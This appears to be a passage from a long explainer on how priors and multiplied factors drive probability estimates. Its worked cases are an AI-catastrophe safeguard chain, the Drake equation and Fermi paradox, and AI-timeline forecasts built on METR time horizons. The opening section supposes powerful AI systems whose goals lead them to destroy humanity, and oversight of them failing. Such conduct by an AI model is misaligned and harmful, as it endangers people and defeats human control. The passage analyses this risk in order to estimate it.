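- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity.
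- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that do have such goals.

If each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing when the ones before it have failed, the probability of destruction is $0.5^4$, or 6.25%.

Grossi points out that the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI systems, which only works if those systems have safe goals. If the third safeguard has failed, that form of oversight is unavailable. Suppose half of the 50% chance of successful oversight depended on it. The chance that oversight fails then rises to 75%, and the probability of destruction to 9.4%. Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%. Counting a research ban as another form of oversight that has already failed brings the total to 10.4%.

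This criticism doesn't affect the formula, because it already uses conditional probabilities. It does change the 50% for oversight, which ignored what the earlier failures would mean. The direction of that change is more certain than its size. The new numbers are no better founded than the old ones, since they come from dividing probability equally among however many forms of oversight the analyst lists, a principle that Grossi acknowledges is controversial.

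Safeguards that nobody has thought of are harder to include. Adding one catch-all safeguard with a 50% chance of failing halves the risk from 6.25% to 3.1%. If the catch-all stands for four separate safeguards, each with a 50% chance of failing, the risk is 0.4%. The evidence doesn't show how many unknown safeguards there are, so Grossi concludes that the estimate can only be stated under some assumption about them.

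He adds that attempting one safeguard can weaken another. After several nuclear accidents, funding for reactor research dried up, which may have delayed safer designs and kept older reactors in use. A ban on AI research could similarly slow work on oversight and still fail to stop someone from building a powerful system. A single probability for oversight averages over cases where a ban is attempted and cases where it isn't. A government deciding whether to impose a ban has to calculate the product twice, once with the ban and once without, using separate probabilities for the later safeguards.

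## A worked case: the Drake equation and the chance that we are alone

The best-known product-form estimate is the Drake equation. The astronomer Frank Drake proposed it in 1961 as a way to estimate $N$, the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect:

$$N=R_*\,f_p\,n_e\,f_l\,f_i\,f_c\,L$$

| Factor | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $R_*$ | Stars that form in the galaxy each year |
| $f_p$ | Fraction of stars with planets |
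| $n_e$ | Habitable planets per star that has planets |
| $f_l$ | Fraction of habitable planets on which life begins |
| $f_i$ | Fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves |
| $f_c$ | Fraction of intelligent civilisations that become detectable |
| $L$ | Years for which they stay detectable |

The first six factors multiply to give the number of detectable civilisations that appear each year. Prantzos (2013) explains in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* that multiplying this rate by their lifetime gives $N$, the number that exist at any one time. If one appears every 10,000 years and lasts 1,000, then $N$ is 0.1, and the galaxy has none most of the time. Astronomers can measure the first factor and have begun to measure the next two. Prantzos considered the other four unknown.

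In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues over lunch where everybody was. Many estimates of $N$ run to thousands or millions, yet nobody has found a sign of another civilisation. This is known as the Fermi paradox. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that it arises because people multiply their best guesses as if they were certain of them.

### A toy model with nine factors

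The simplest example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" multiplies nine factors to get the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2, and the galaxy has 100 billion stars.

Using the midpoint, 0.1, for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star. The expected number of civilisations is then 100, and the probability of an empty galaxy is $e^{-100}$, or about 4 in $10^{44}$. Sandberg and colleagues instead drew each factor at random from its range, repeated the calculation many times, and found a 21% probability of an empty galaxy.

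The expected number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, but half of the random draws give an expected number below about 9, and a quarter give one below 1. The uncertainty does not average out across stars because they all share the same factors, as in the earlier example of a billion sites.

The 21% still depends on the ranges. If each factor lay between 0.05 and 0.15, the midpoint would again be 0.1 and the expected number 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy would be well under one in a thousand. The result of the real equation also depends heavily on how wide the ranges are.

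### Two sets of inputs

Sandberg and colleagues chose the ranges in two ways. First, they collected dozens of published estimates, picked one value at random for each factor, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. The mean was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100. In 30% of the draws $N$ was below 1, which they treat as being alone in the galaxy. In 10% it was below $10^{-10}$, which they treat as being alone in the observable universe.

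They also estimated how much these percentages depend on which publications happened to be in the collection. The 30% could have been anywhere from 27% to 52%, and the 10% anywhere from 0.2% to 20%. The second interval is wide because the result depends on a few very low published values. Fodor, a critic of the paper, looked up seven of the lowest values for life and intelligence. He could check six, found four of them misreported, and thought none rested on scientific evidence.

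For the second method, Sandberg and colleagues chose distributions that they thought represented current knowledge. The table also gives each factor's share of the variance, calculated from their inputs.

| Factor | Prior | Variance share |
|---|---|---|
| $R_*$ | Log-uniform, 1 to 100 | 0.04% |
| $f_p$ | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 | 0.01% |
| $n_e$ | Log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 | 0.01% |
| $f_l$ | $1-e^{-x}$, where $x$ is log-normal with median 1 and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude | 99.2% |
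| $f_i$ | Log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 | 0.09% |
| $f_c$ | Log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 | 0.04% |
| $L$ | Log-uniform, 100 to 10 billion years | 0.6% |

Here $x$ is the average number of times life would begin on a habitable planet. The mean of $N$ was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. The chance that we were alone was 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe.

### How much the life factor decides

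Almost all of the variance comes from the life factor. When Sandberg and colleagues set the other six factors to the most optimistic published values, with no uncertainty, they still got a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 32% chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

We can test the result by changing only the standard deviation of $x$. The table uses a normal approximation, which gives 39% where their simulation gave 38%.

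| Standard deviation of $x$, in orders of magnitude | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 39% |
| 100 | 45% |

If the prior has a median of 1, half of its probability falls on rates at which life is common, so the chance that we are alone in the observable universe stays below 50% however wide the prior is. The chance also depends on the median. With a standard deviation of 50, raising the median by 10 orders of magnitude lowers the chance to 32%, and reducing it by 20 orders raises the chance to 55%. Sandberg and colleagues said it was highly unclear where the median should be and chose a high value to make their own case harder.

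Other people got a different result when they reran the model because they used different units. Fodor put the chance that we are alone at 47% for the galaxy and 26% for the observable universe, and *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* reports 48% and 26%. Both analyses used the 50 as a standard deviation in natural logarithms, which is only 21.7 orders of magnitude. This narrower spread accounts for the 26%.

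### The case for such a wide prior

Sandberg and colleagues divide $x$ into three parts: the time available for life to begin, the volume of suitable material, and the rate per unit of volume and time. The time could be 10 million years, if life can begin only during a rare geological phase, or as much as 10 billion. The volume could vary by 20 orders of magnitude or more, because the right conditions might exist across much of a planet's surface or only in thin films with unusual concentrations of chemicals.

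Most of the width of the distribution comes from the rate at which life arises. If life requires a large molecular structure and chemistry finds it by random search, the waiting time grows exponentially with the size of the structure, so modest uncertainty about the size becomes uncertainty of many orders of magnitude about the rate. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" compares this to protein folding, where a random search for the right shape of a moderate-sized protein would take far more than $10^{200}$ times the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has favoured ones that do. Before life existed, some other process would have had to provide a similar shortcut, and any such process is speculative. The paper settles on a total range of at least 200 orders of magnitude, which is four standard deviations of 50 orders of magnitude each.

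This argument gives good reason to include very low rates, but much less reason to choose 50 over 20. It also does not justify the top of the distribution, where life would begin more than $10^{30}$ times on a typical planet. The software company Lumina, which rebuilt the model, considered even the narrower prior implausibly wide. Excluding the absurdly high rates, those above $10^{20}$ per planet, would raise the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 39% to 60%, because life would be common at all the excluded rates.

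Fodor's main objection was that only the life factor was treated this way, while the range for intelligence came from published estimates. When he gave the life factor a log-uniform prior over the range of published estimates, excluding a few outliers, the chance that we are alone was 50% for the galaxy but fell to 0.004% for the observable universe. With his own preferred inputs, which put the life factor between 0.01 and 1 and included habitable moons, the chance was 6% for the galaxy and practically zero for the observable universe.

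Fodor also argued that the structure of the equation favours low answers. A fraction cannot exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily close to 0, so extra uncertainty mostly adds low values. For example, Sandberg and colleagues treat the possibility of other genetic systems as a source of uncertainty, which lengthens the lower tail, even though another way for life to begin should make life more likely. One of Fodor's harshest critics accepted this point.

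That critic rejected the lower limit of 0.01. Justifying it would require showing that a short chain of RNA can copy itself, or that enough different chains can do so for chemistry to find one readily. Fodor had relied partly on Lineweaver and Davis's lower limit of 13%, which came mostly from their uniform prior. Other replies pointed out that the paradox requires a confident lower bound on every factor, so it disappears if any factor lacks one. One commenter added that even a 6% chance of an empty galaxy implies that civilisations are sparse enough for us to have missed them. Another doubted this, because travel between galaxies is probably possible and somebody might have reached us by now.

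These replies defend the claim that an empty sky should not astonish us. That claim requires only that very low rates have a probability of several per cent, and nobody has evidence that rules such rates out. The replies do not defend the 38% figure. A commenter on Lumina's article pointed out that one could just as well give the optimists and the pessimists a 50% chance each of being right, then announce a 50% chance that we are alone.

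The claim about the galaxy is also less sensitive to the prior than the claim about the observable universe. Lumina found a 10% chance of an empty galaxy even if life begins on every habitable planet, because civilisations might be rare or short-lived for other reasons. The chance was 23% with a broad prior that favours small values of the life factor but excludes extremely small ones. It was 84% with separate log-uniform priors on the three parts of $x$, an alternative that Sandberg and colleagues also used.

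### A prior over the number of conditions

Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, looked for a prior that could include extremely low probabilities without being dominated by them. Such probabilities do dominate a log-uniform prior. If its lower bound reflects the number of possible states of the observable universe, it covers about $10^{122}$ orders of magnitude, and we would have company in only about 21 of them. The prior probability of company is then so small that no evidence could overcome it, because any apparent detection is far more likely to be a mistake or a fraud than a true detection.

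Lacki starts instead from the number of conditions that a planet must meet for intelligence to evolve. If there are $k$ independent conditions and each has a probability of one half, the chance per planet is $2^{-k}$. Ten conditions give about one in a thousand, and a hundred give about one in $10^{30}$. Since nobody knows even the order of magnitude of $k$, Lacki makes the prior uniform in $\log k$. This is nearly the same as making it uniform in the logarithm of the logarithm of the probability, hence the name "log log prior". With $n$ planets and a lowest allowed probability of $e^{-S}$, the chance that others exist in the observable universe is approximately

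$$\frac{\ln(1+\ln n)}{\ln(1+S)}$$

Lacki takes $n$ to be $4.9\times10^{20}$ and bases $S$ on the number of possible genome sequences, which gives $S=4\times10^9$ and an 18% chance that others exist. Basing $S$ on the states of the observable universe instead raises it to $2.9\times10^{122}$ but lowers the chance only to 1.4%. Under a log-uniform prior, the same change would lower the chance from about one in 80 million to about $10^{-121}$. Lacki's highest estimate is 47%, which assumes a smaller $S$ and many more places where intelligence could arise.

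A discovery can also persuade someone who holds the log log prior. Lacki imagines a survey of 10 billion planets that reports one with intelligent life. Even with a lowest allowed probability of $10^{-10^{100}}$, someone with the log log prior would believe the report if the chance of an error were below about one in ten thousand, while someone with a log-uniform prior would need that chance to be below about $10^{-100}$.

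This makes the prior more useful, but the 18% is still a prior probability. It comes from assumptions about conditions and genomes, without any observation of other planets. The estimates for the observable universe now range from almost zero to more than 80%:

| Source of the prior | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimates, resampled | 30% | 10% |
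| Sandberg and colleagues' own distributions | 52% | 38% |
| Fodor, with the life factor limited to published values | 50% | 0.004% |
| Fodor's preferred inputs | 6% | About 0% |
| Lacki's main estimate | – | 82% |

### What an empty sky changes

The estimates so far do not use the observation that nobody has found another civilisation. To include it, Sandberg and colleagues multiply the prior for $N$ by the probability of finding nothing. For instance, if there are $N$ civilisations spread evenly through a galaxy of volume $V$, the probability that none is within a distance $d$ of us is

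$$P(\text{none within }d\mid N)=e^{-\frac{4\pi}{3}d^3N/V}$$

The preprint prints one minus this expression, which is the probability that there is at least one.

Finding nothing lowers the estimate of the product, and the reduction has to come from the factors. Suppose the logarithms of the factors have independent normal priors with variances $\sigma_i^2$. If an observation lowers the expected logarithm of the product by $D$, the expected logarithm of factor $i$ falls by

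$$\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}\,D$$

The fraction in front of $D$ is the factor's share of the total variance. If two factors have standard deviations of 3 and 1 orders of magnitude, their variances are 9 and 1, so the first accounts for 90% of the reduction and the second for 10%. If the product turns out to be 4 orders of magnitude lower than expected, the estimate of the first factor falls by 3.6 orders, or about 4,000-fold, and the estimate of the second by 0.4 orders, or about 2.5-fold. This difference comes entirely from the widths of the priors.

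The Drake factors do not have normal priors, but the results that Sandberg and colleagues report follow the same pattern:

| Observation | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe | Median life factor | Median lifetime, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% | 0.64 | 1,000,000 |
| No civilisation at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| None within 18 parsecs (59 light years) | 57% | 42% | 0.000003 | 450,000 |
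| No civilisation using a whole galaxy's energy | 66% | 54% | $4\times10^{-19}$ | 900,000 |
| No settlement of our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% | $3\times10^{-38}$ | 1,000,000 |

Checking 1,000 stars lowers the median life factor sevenfold but changes our beliefs much less. It mainly excludes galaxies with hundreds of millions of civilisations, which had less than 2% of the prior probability. Excluding them moves the median this much because the prior is very wide, so a small change in probability corresponds to a large change in the rate.

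The last two rows are also less reliable than the others. Lumina could not reproduce them, and found that the printed formula for galaxy-wide civilisations does not contain $N$, although a supplement has a more plausible version. The settlement result depends on the assumption that a civilisation that arises early enough will spread across the galaxy.

### Whether the silence is bad news for us

Sandberg and colleagues conclude that our failure to find other civilisations does not justify pessimism about our own future. The worry is that if life and intelligence are common, something must stop civilisations from becoming visible, and it could be about to stop ours. However, the life factor has by far the widest prior, so finding nobody mainly suggests that life rarely begins, a step we have already passed, and provides only very weak evidence that civilisations are short-lived.

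This conclusion depends on the same wide prior as the 38%. If we learned that life begins on every habitable planet, the lifetime's share of the variance would rise from 0.6% to 77%. It would be 74% if we used Fodor's range of 0.01 to 1 for the life factor and left the other inputs unchanged. Most of the reduction in $N$ would then come from a shorter estimated lifetime. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion can fail if the uncertainty about the past steps shrinks to less than 7 orders of magnitude, or if $f_c$, the chance of becoming detectable, turns out to be radically uncertain.

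The settlement row cannot test the claim about lifetimes because its formula uses $N/L$, the rate at which civilisations appear. $L$ cancels out, so the row's median could not have moved. The formula also omits the chance that a civilisation destroys itself before it spreads, which is what the pessimists fear.

*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) uses another model and reaches a different result. It searches for combinations of parameters under which we would expect no contact, and finds that they tend to involve short-lived civilisations and frequent extinctions of all life on a planet. The other parameters lean only very slightly towards particular values. Because the search covers only the ranges that the model allows, these results also depend on how widely each parameter can vary.

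### Counting ourselves, and finding others

We have also observed one civilisation, our own. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* treats this as data. If the expected number of civilisations in the observable universe is $n$, the probability of at least one is $1-e^{-n}$, which is below 5% when $n$ is less than 0.051. Discarding these values lowers the chance that $n$ is below 1 from 26% to 2.4%. For the galaxy, the chance that the expected number is below 1 falls only from 48% to 32%.

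The limit of 0.051 assumes that our civilisation had to arise within the observable universe. Lacki instead assumes that the universe is practically infinite, so some civilisation was bound to arise somewhere and our existence leaves the prior unchanged. Even if the expected number of civilisations is above 1, we could still be alone. With $n=1$, and given that we exist, the chance of at least one other civilisation is 42%.

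Finding a second origin of life would do more to settle the matter. Lumina calculated that discovering microbes on Saturn's moon Titan would lower the chance of an empty galaxy from 48.5% to 6.6% under one of the wide priors, and from 84% to 6.6% under the other. Both priors imply that life begins either almost everywhere or almost nowhere, and the discovery would leave only the first possibility. As with the earlier example of life on Mars, this holds only if life on Titan began independently of life on Earth.

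Around other stars, astronomers would have to rely on chemical signs of life, and processes without life can sometimes produce the same signs. Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, considers a perfect detector. Let $f$ be the fraction of planets where life produces the sign and $c$ the chance that something else does. A planet then tests positive with probability

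$$1-(1-f)(1-c)$$

The survey measures only this combination, just as the biased instrument measured only the sum of the true value and the bias. With broad priors for both unknowns, Kipping finds that strong evidence of life (a Bayes factor above 10) would require surveying about 10,000 planets or more. The Habitable Worlds Observatory, a proposed space telescope, would examine about 25.

Kipping proposes comparing two groups of planets that differ in how often they have life but not in how often other processes produce false signs of it. A survey of 24 planets could then give strong evidence of life in 24% of its possible outcomes, and a survey of 76 planets could do so in at least half. Astronomers would first have to find two such groups and defend the assumption that false signs are equally common in both.

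## A worked case: forecasts of when advanced AI arrives

Any forecast of when AI will match human experts in every field needs assumptions that go beyond the data. Forecasters have mainly either chosen an explicit prior for how long such a project takes or fitted a curve to past progress and extended it. The choice of curve also acts as a prior, though few people would call it one, because it makes some dates probable and others improbable before the later data arrive.

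### An explicit prior, starting in 1956

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) estimates when someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research became a field, and has since heard only how much effort is going into it and that nobody has succeeded. The report works out when that person, in about 2020, should expect AGI to arrive.

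Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the method as a series of trials, each of which either produces AGI or fails. In the simplest version, every calendar year is one trial. Laplace's rule of succession, which follows from a uniform prior, would give the first trial a 50% chance of success, and hardly anyone would defend that for 1956. Davidson therefore used a generalised rule in which the analyst chooses the first-trial probability. In beta terms, the prior is Beta$(1,b)$, under which the probability of $k$ failures in a row is $b/(b+k)$. Dividing the value for $n+m$ failures by the value for $n$ gives the chance that the next $m$ trials also fail, and subtracting that from 1 gives

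$$P(\text{success in the next }m\mid n\text{ failures})=\frac{m}{b+n+m},\qquad b=\frac{1}{\text{first-trial probability}}-1$$

From 1956 to 2020 there were 64 failed trials, and a forecast to 2036 covers 16 more.

| First-trial probability | $b$ | Success within 16 years, ignoring the record | After 64 years without success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 | 94% | 19.8% |
| 1/100 | 99 | 13.9% | 8.9% |
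| 1/300 | 299 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 999 | 1.6% | 1.5% |

Davidson considered the last three rows plausible and put his central estimate at 1/300. In that row, 64 years of failure lower the forecast by less than one percentage point, whereas the forecast varies sixfold across the last three rows. The prior counts as much as 300 trials, so it outweighs the 64 observed ones. The failures are also weak evidence for choosing between these rows. A run of 64 failures is 94% likely if the first-trial probability is 1/1000 and 61% likely if it is 1/100, a Bayes factor of only 1.5.

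Davidson picked his range by comparing AGI with other ambitious research goals, earlier high-impact technologies and famous mathematical conjectures. A commenter on the same explainer on LessWrong called the approach useless because the "first trial" is not a clear-cut event and so cannot have a sensible probability. But the formula does not really need a first trial. Under this prior, the chance of success reaches one half after $b$ years, so the three choices correspond to median waits of 99, 299 and 999 years from the start of the field in 1956. People can debate those waits without defining a first trial. The objection still has force, since someone who finds a median of 299 years arbitrary will find a first-trial probability of 1/300 just as arbitrary.

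The report also counted trials by the amount of research or computing power that went into AI. Both were growing, so later years counted as more trials. Suppose the 16 years to 2036 bring as much research as the previous 64. If past research counts as 64 trials, the next 16 years contain another 64, and with $b=299$ the forecast rises from 4.2% to 15%. Changing the start date has a much smaller effect. Starting the calendar-year count 36 years earlier lowers the forecast from 4.2% to 3.9%. Davidson also tried treating AGI as several achievements that must all happen, like the steps in estimates of AI risk, and giving some probability to AGI being impossible. His overall estimate was about 8% by 2036, and other plausible choices gave results from 1% to 18%.

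One reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* thought the forecast should be earlier for a different reason. People who ask when AI will arrive become more numerous as it gets closer, so a randomly chosen one should expect it to arrive soon. If their number grows exponentially, half of them live within the last doubling period before AI arrives. But this argument depends on treating oneself as a random draw from that group, which is as contestable here as in the debate about life on other planets.

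The report is now of historical interest, as its calendar-year formula shows. By the end of 2026 the record has 70 failures, and the chance of success by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 2.6%. The formula counts six years of extraordinary progress as six more failures because it uses no information about how close researchers have come. Davidson designed it that way to give people a starting point they could update with other evidence. With the same settings, the chance of success during 2027 is 0.27%. Raising that to the 35–65% that some forecasters now give for a similar milestone would take a Bayes factor of roughly 200 to 700, and evidence that strong has to come from what researchers have achieved.

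### The shape of the curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027. Part of the forecast behind it extended a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and estimates how a model's success rate falls on tasks that take people longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works.

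The forecasters needed to know when horizons would be long enough for an AI to replace the best human programmers. If reaching that level takes $k$ doublings and each takes a time $T$, exponential growth gets there after $kT$. The forecasters also gave substantial weight to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total is then

$$T\left(1+0.9+0.9^2+\dots+0.9^{k-1}\right)=10\,T\left(1-0.9^k\right)$$

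This never exceeds $10T$, however large $k$ is. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting value. The target in the table is 2,048 hours, about one working year.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 13 | 65 months | 37 months |
| About 1 second | 23 | 115 months | 46 months |
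| About 1 millisecond | 33 | 165 months | 48 months |

Making the first AI a million times less capable, by this measure, delays the superexponential date by less than a year. Keeping the real starting point but changing the curve moves the date by more than two years.

One of the main complaints in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, was that the superexponential assumption affected the forecast date more than the measurements did. The model was simple, at roughly 300 lines of code, and titotal showed this by rerunning it with other starting horizons. titotal also extended the assumed curve backwards. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, a doubling ten steps before a 5-month one would have taken 14 months. Curves of this kind matched the recorded horizons poorly.

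METR's own analysis supports the same conclusion. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which also becomes infinite at a finite date. METR had no reason to fit a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off, because growth had not slowed. METR warns that when a logistic curve is fitted only to its early part, small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. The data up to 2025 were enough to estimate the growth rate but did not identify the ceiling, in the sense used for the biased instrument.

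The forecasters had an argument for acceleration that did not come from the fit. Someone who can carry out a one-year project needs few new skills for a two-year project, whereas going from one hour to two may require many, so later doublings could be easier. AI systems might also speed up the research that improves them. Both are reasonable grounds for including superexponential curves, but neither supports 10% in particular or a smooth curve that begins immediately.

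Reactions to the critique differed mostly over how closely a forecast must match the past. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the challenge but argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match. *The practical value of flawed models* was more sympathetic, since its author had earlier set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero in the same code because the assumption looked suspect. The forecasters corresponded with titotal and released a revised model on 8 June 2025, shortly before the critique appeared. titotal thought the revision answered some of the objections but not most of them. The forecasters also defended publishing an imperfect model, arguing that it showed readers where the dates came from and gave critics something to test.

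They later replaced the model, and their dates moved both earlier and later. By early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the scenario's quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

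In August the forecasters conceded much of the point about the curve. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that a huge weakness of the method is that people disagree strongly about superexponential growth, in ways that lead to "vastly different predictions". They said another weakness is that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to a fully automated programmer, or whether any finite horizon does. They therefore also began to use other measures, mainly how much AI speeds up the work of programmers at leading AI companies.

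### What METR's measurements establish

Time horizons have grown quickly since that dispute. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

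The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, re-estimated both after allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. Each task's human time is usually an average over a few successful attempts, and some tasks have no successful attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would change them by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The check could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would change the slope.

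METR's own tests give similar results. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), one way of correcting for noisy task times lowers the horizons of leading models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. At the current growth rate, a 30% reduction equals less than two months of growth, and a 60% reduction equals just under five.

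Choosing which tasks and years to include has a bigger effect on the slope. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR added longer tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, while the estimate for the whole record stayed at 196 days. The forecast therefore depends on whether one extrapolates from the whole record or only its recent part. *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at ten times a year, compared with about three times a year before 2024, and predicted that it would slow again once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, took up a sizeable part of companies' computing budgets. That prediction depends on what caused the faster growth, so a closer fit to the horizons could not confirm it.

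The time-horizon scale may also distort the trend. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to test whether difficulty for AI rises at a regular rate as tasks take people longer. The rate is close to regular except between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, where difficulty hardly rises. A small improvement in ability would take a model across that range and double its time horizon nearly four times, so steady progress could look like a burst.

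All these measurements use tasks that a computer can grade. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers scored new AI evaluations designed by models and found none useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

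### The forecast of November 2026

The current forecast relies less on time horizons than on an estimate of how fast research is progressing at one company. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers with unusual access to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, concluded that progress there was about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the baseline was the period from March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

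Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The term refers to roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

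They reached the 2027 date by several routes:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending recent growth in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per point of a general capability score | July or December 2027 |
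| Their full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates lie within about a year and a half of each other, even though some of the curves are straight lines and others are exponentials. That is an improvement on 2025, when the choice of curve alone could move the date by more than two years. But the methods share evidence, much of it from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than five independent forecasts would provide. The fourth row has two dates because the result depends on an assumption about the past. The date is December if the staff's reports of earlier speed-ups are accurate, and July if AI was providing no meaningful speed-up a year ago.

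The last row is a simple Bayesian update. The forecasters kept their priors for the model's parameters, simulated many futures and discarded those that did not match METR's finding. The finding had a prior probability below 4%, so the forecast now comes from parameter combinations that they had considered unlikely, in a part of the prior they had little reason to refine. The result depends on what else they require of the simulations. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the predicted date moved later, because the runs that met this requirement had been accelerating less sharply. Lifland and colleagues are still investigating why their model gave the finding such a low probability, and call that analysis highly preliminary.

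So the November forecast responds strongly to data, but readers can check only part of that data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The 80% is also a judgement. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 1.74, while 40% would be 1.32. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration, which would make AI's share smaller.

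His more important objection concerns the step from an AI that excels at AI research to one that excels at everything. People who expect that step to be slow usually think it needs data from outside AI research that will take a long time to collect. METR studied only AI research, so its findings give them no reason to change their minds. The 35–65% therefore depends on how the forecasters model that step, but the superhuman researcher's date does not.

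Davidson, whose 2021 report relied on very little data, makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He updates strongly towards AI research being automated soon, but only moderately towards progress then accelerating into superintelligence. A twofold speed-up not caused by extra computing power would rule out the view that computing power already limits research severely, but not the view that it will do so later, which he had always found more plausible.

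### Swapping the curve and the starting data

A reader can run a small sensitivity analysis on any forecast that extends a trend:

1. Write down the starting value, the growth rate, the curve and the target, and calculate the date.
2. Keep the data and change the curve. Let growth speed up, let it slow down, and try the rate from a longer stretch of the record.
3. Go back to the original curve and change the starting value by as much as the measurement could be wrong.
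4. Change the target to another level that an informed person might choose.
5. Compare the shifts, all in months.

Here we apply the procedure to METR's November figures, using a 50% time horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) as an example target. Nobody has shown that this target corresponds to an automated researcher.

| Change | Months from November 2026 | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| None: 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months | 22 | – |
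| Starting horizon 2.3 times higher | 18 | −4 |
| Starting horizon 2.3 times lower | 27 | +4 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter than the last | 17 | −5 |
| Each doubling 10% longer than the last | 29 | +7 |
| Doubling time from the whole record, 196 days | 40 | +18 |
| Target of one working month | 9 | −13 |
| Target of ten working years | 34 | +12 |

Choosing an accelerating curve instead of an exponential one now changes the forecast date by 5 to 7 months, compared with 28 months in the earlier example, which started from a 15-minute horizon. Models have since completed about half of the doublings in that example, so the curves have less room to diverge. The date now depends most on the choice of target and whether the recent growth rate continues. But if no finite horizon is enough, the choice of curve matters most again, because exponential growth never reaches an infinite horizon, while the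 accelerating curve reaches it in 36 months.

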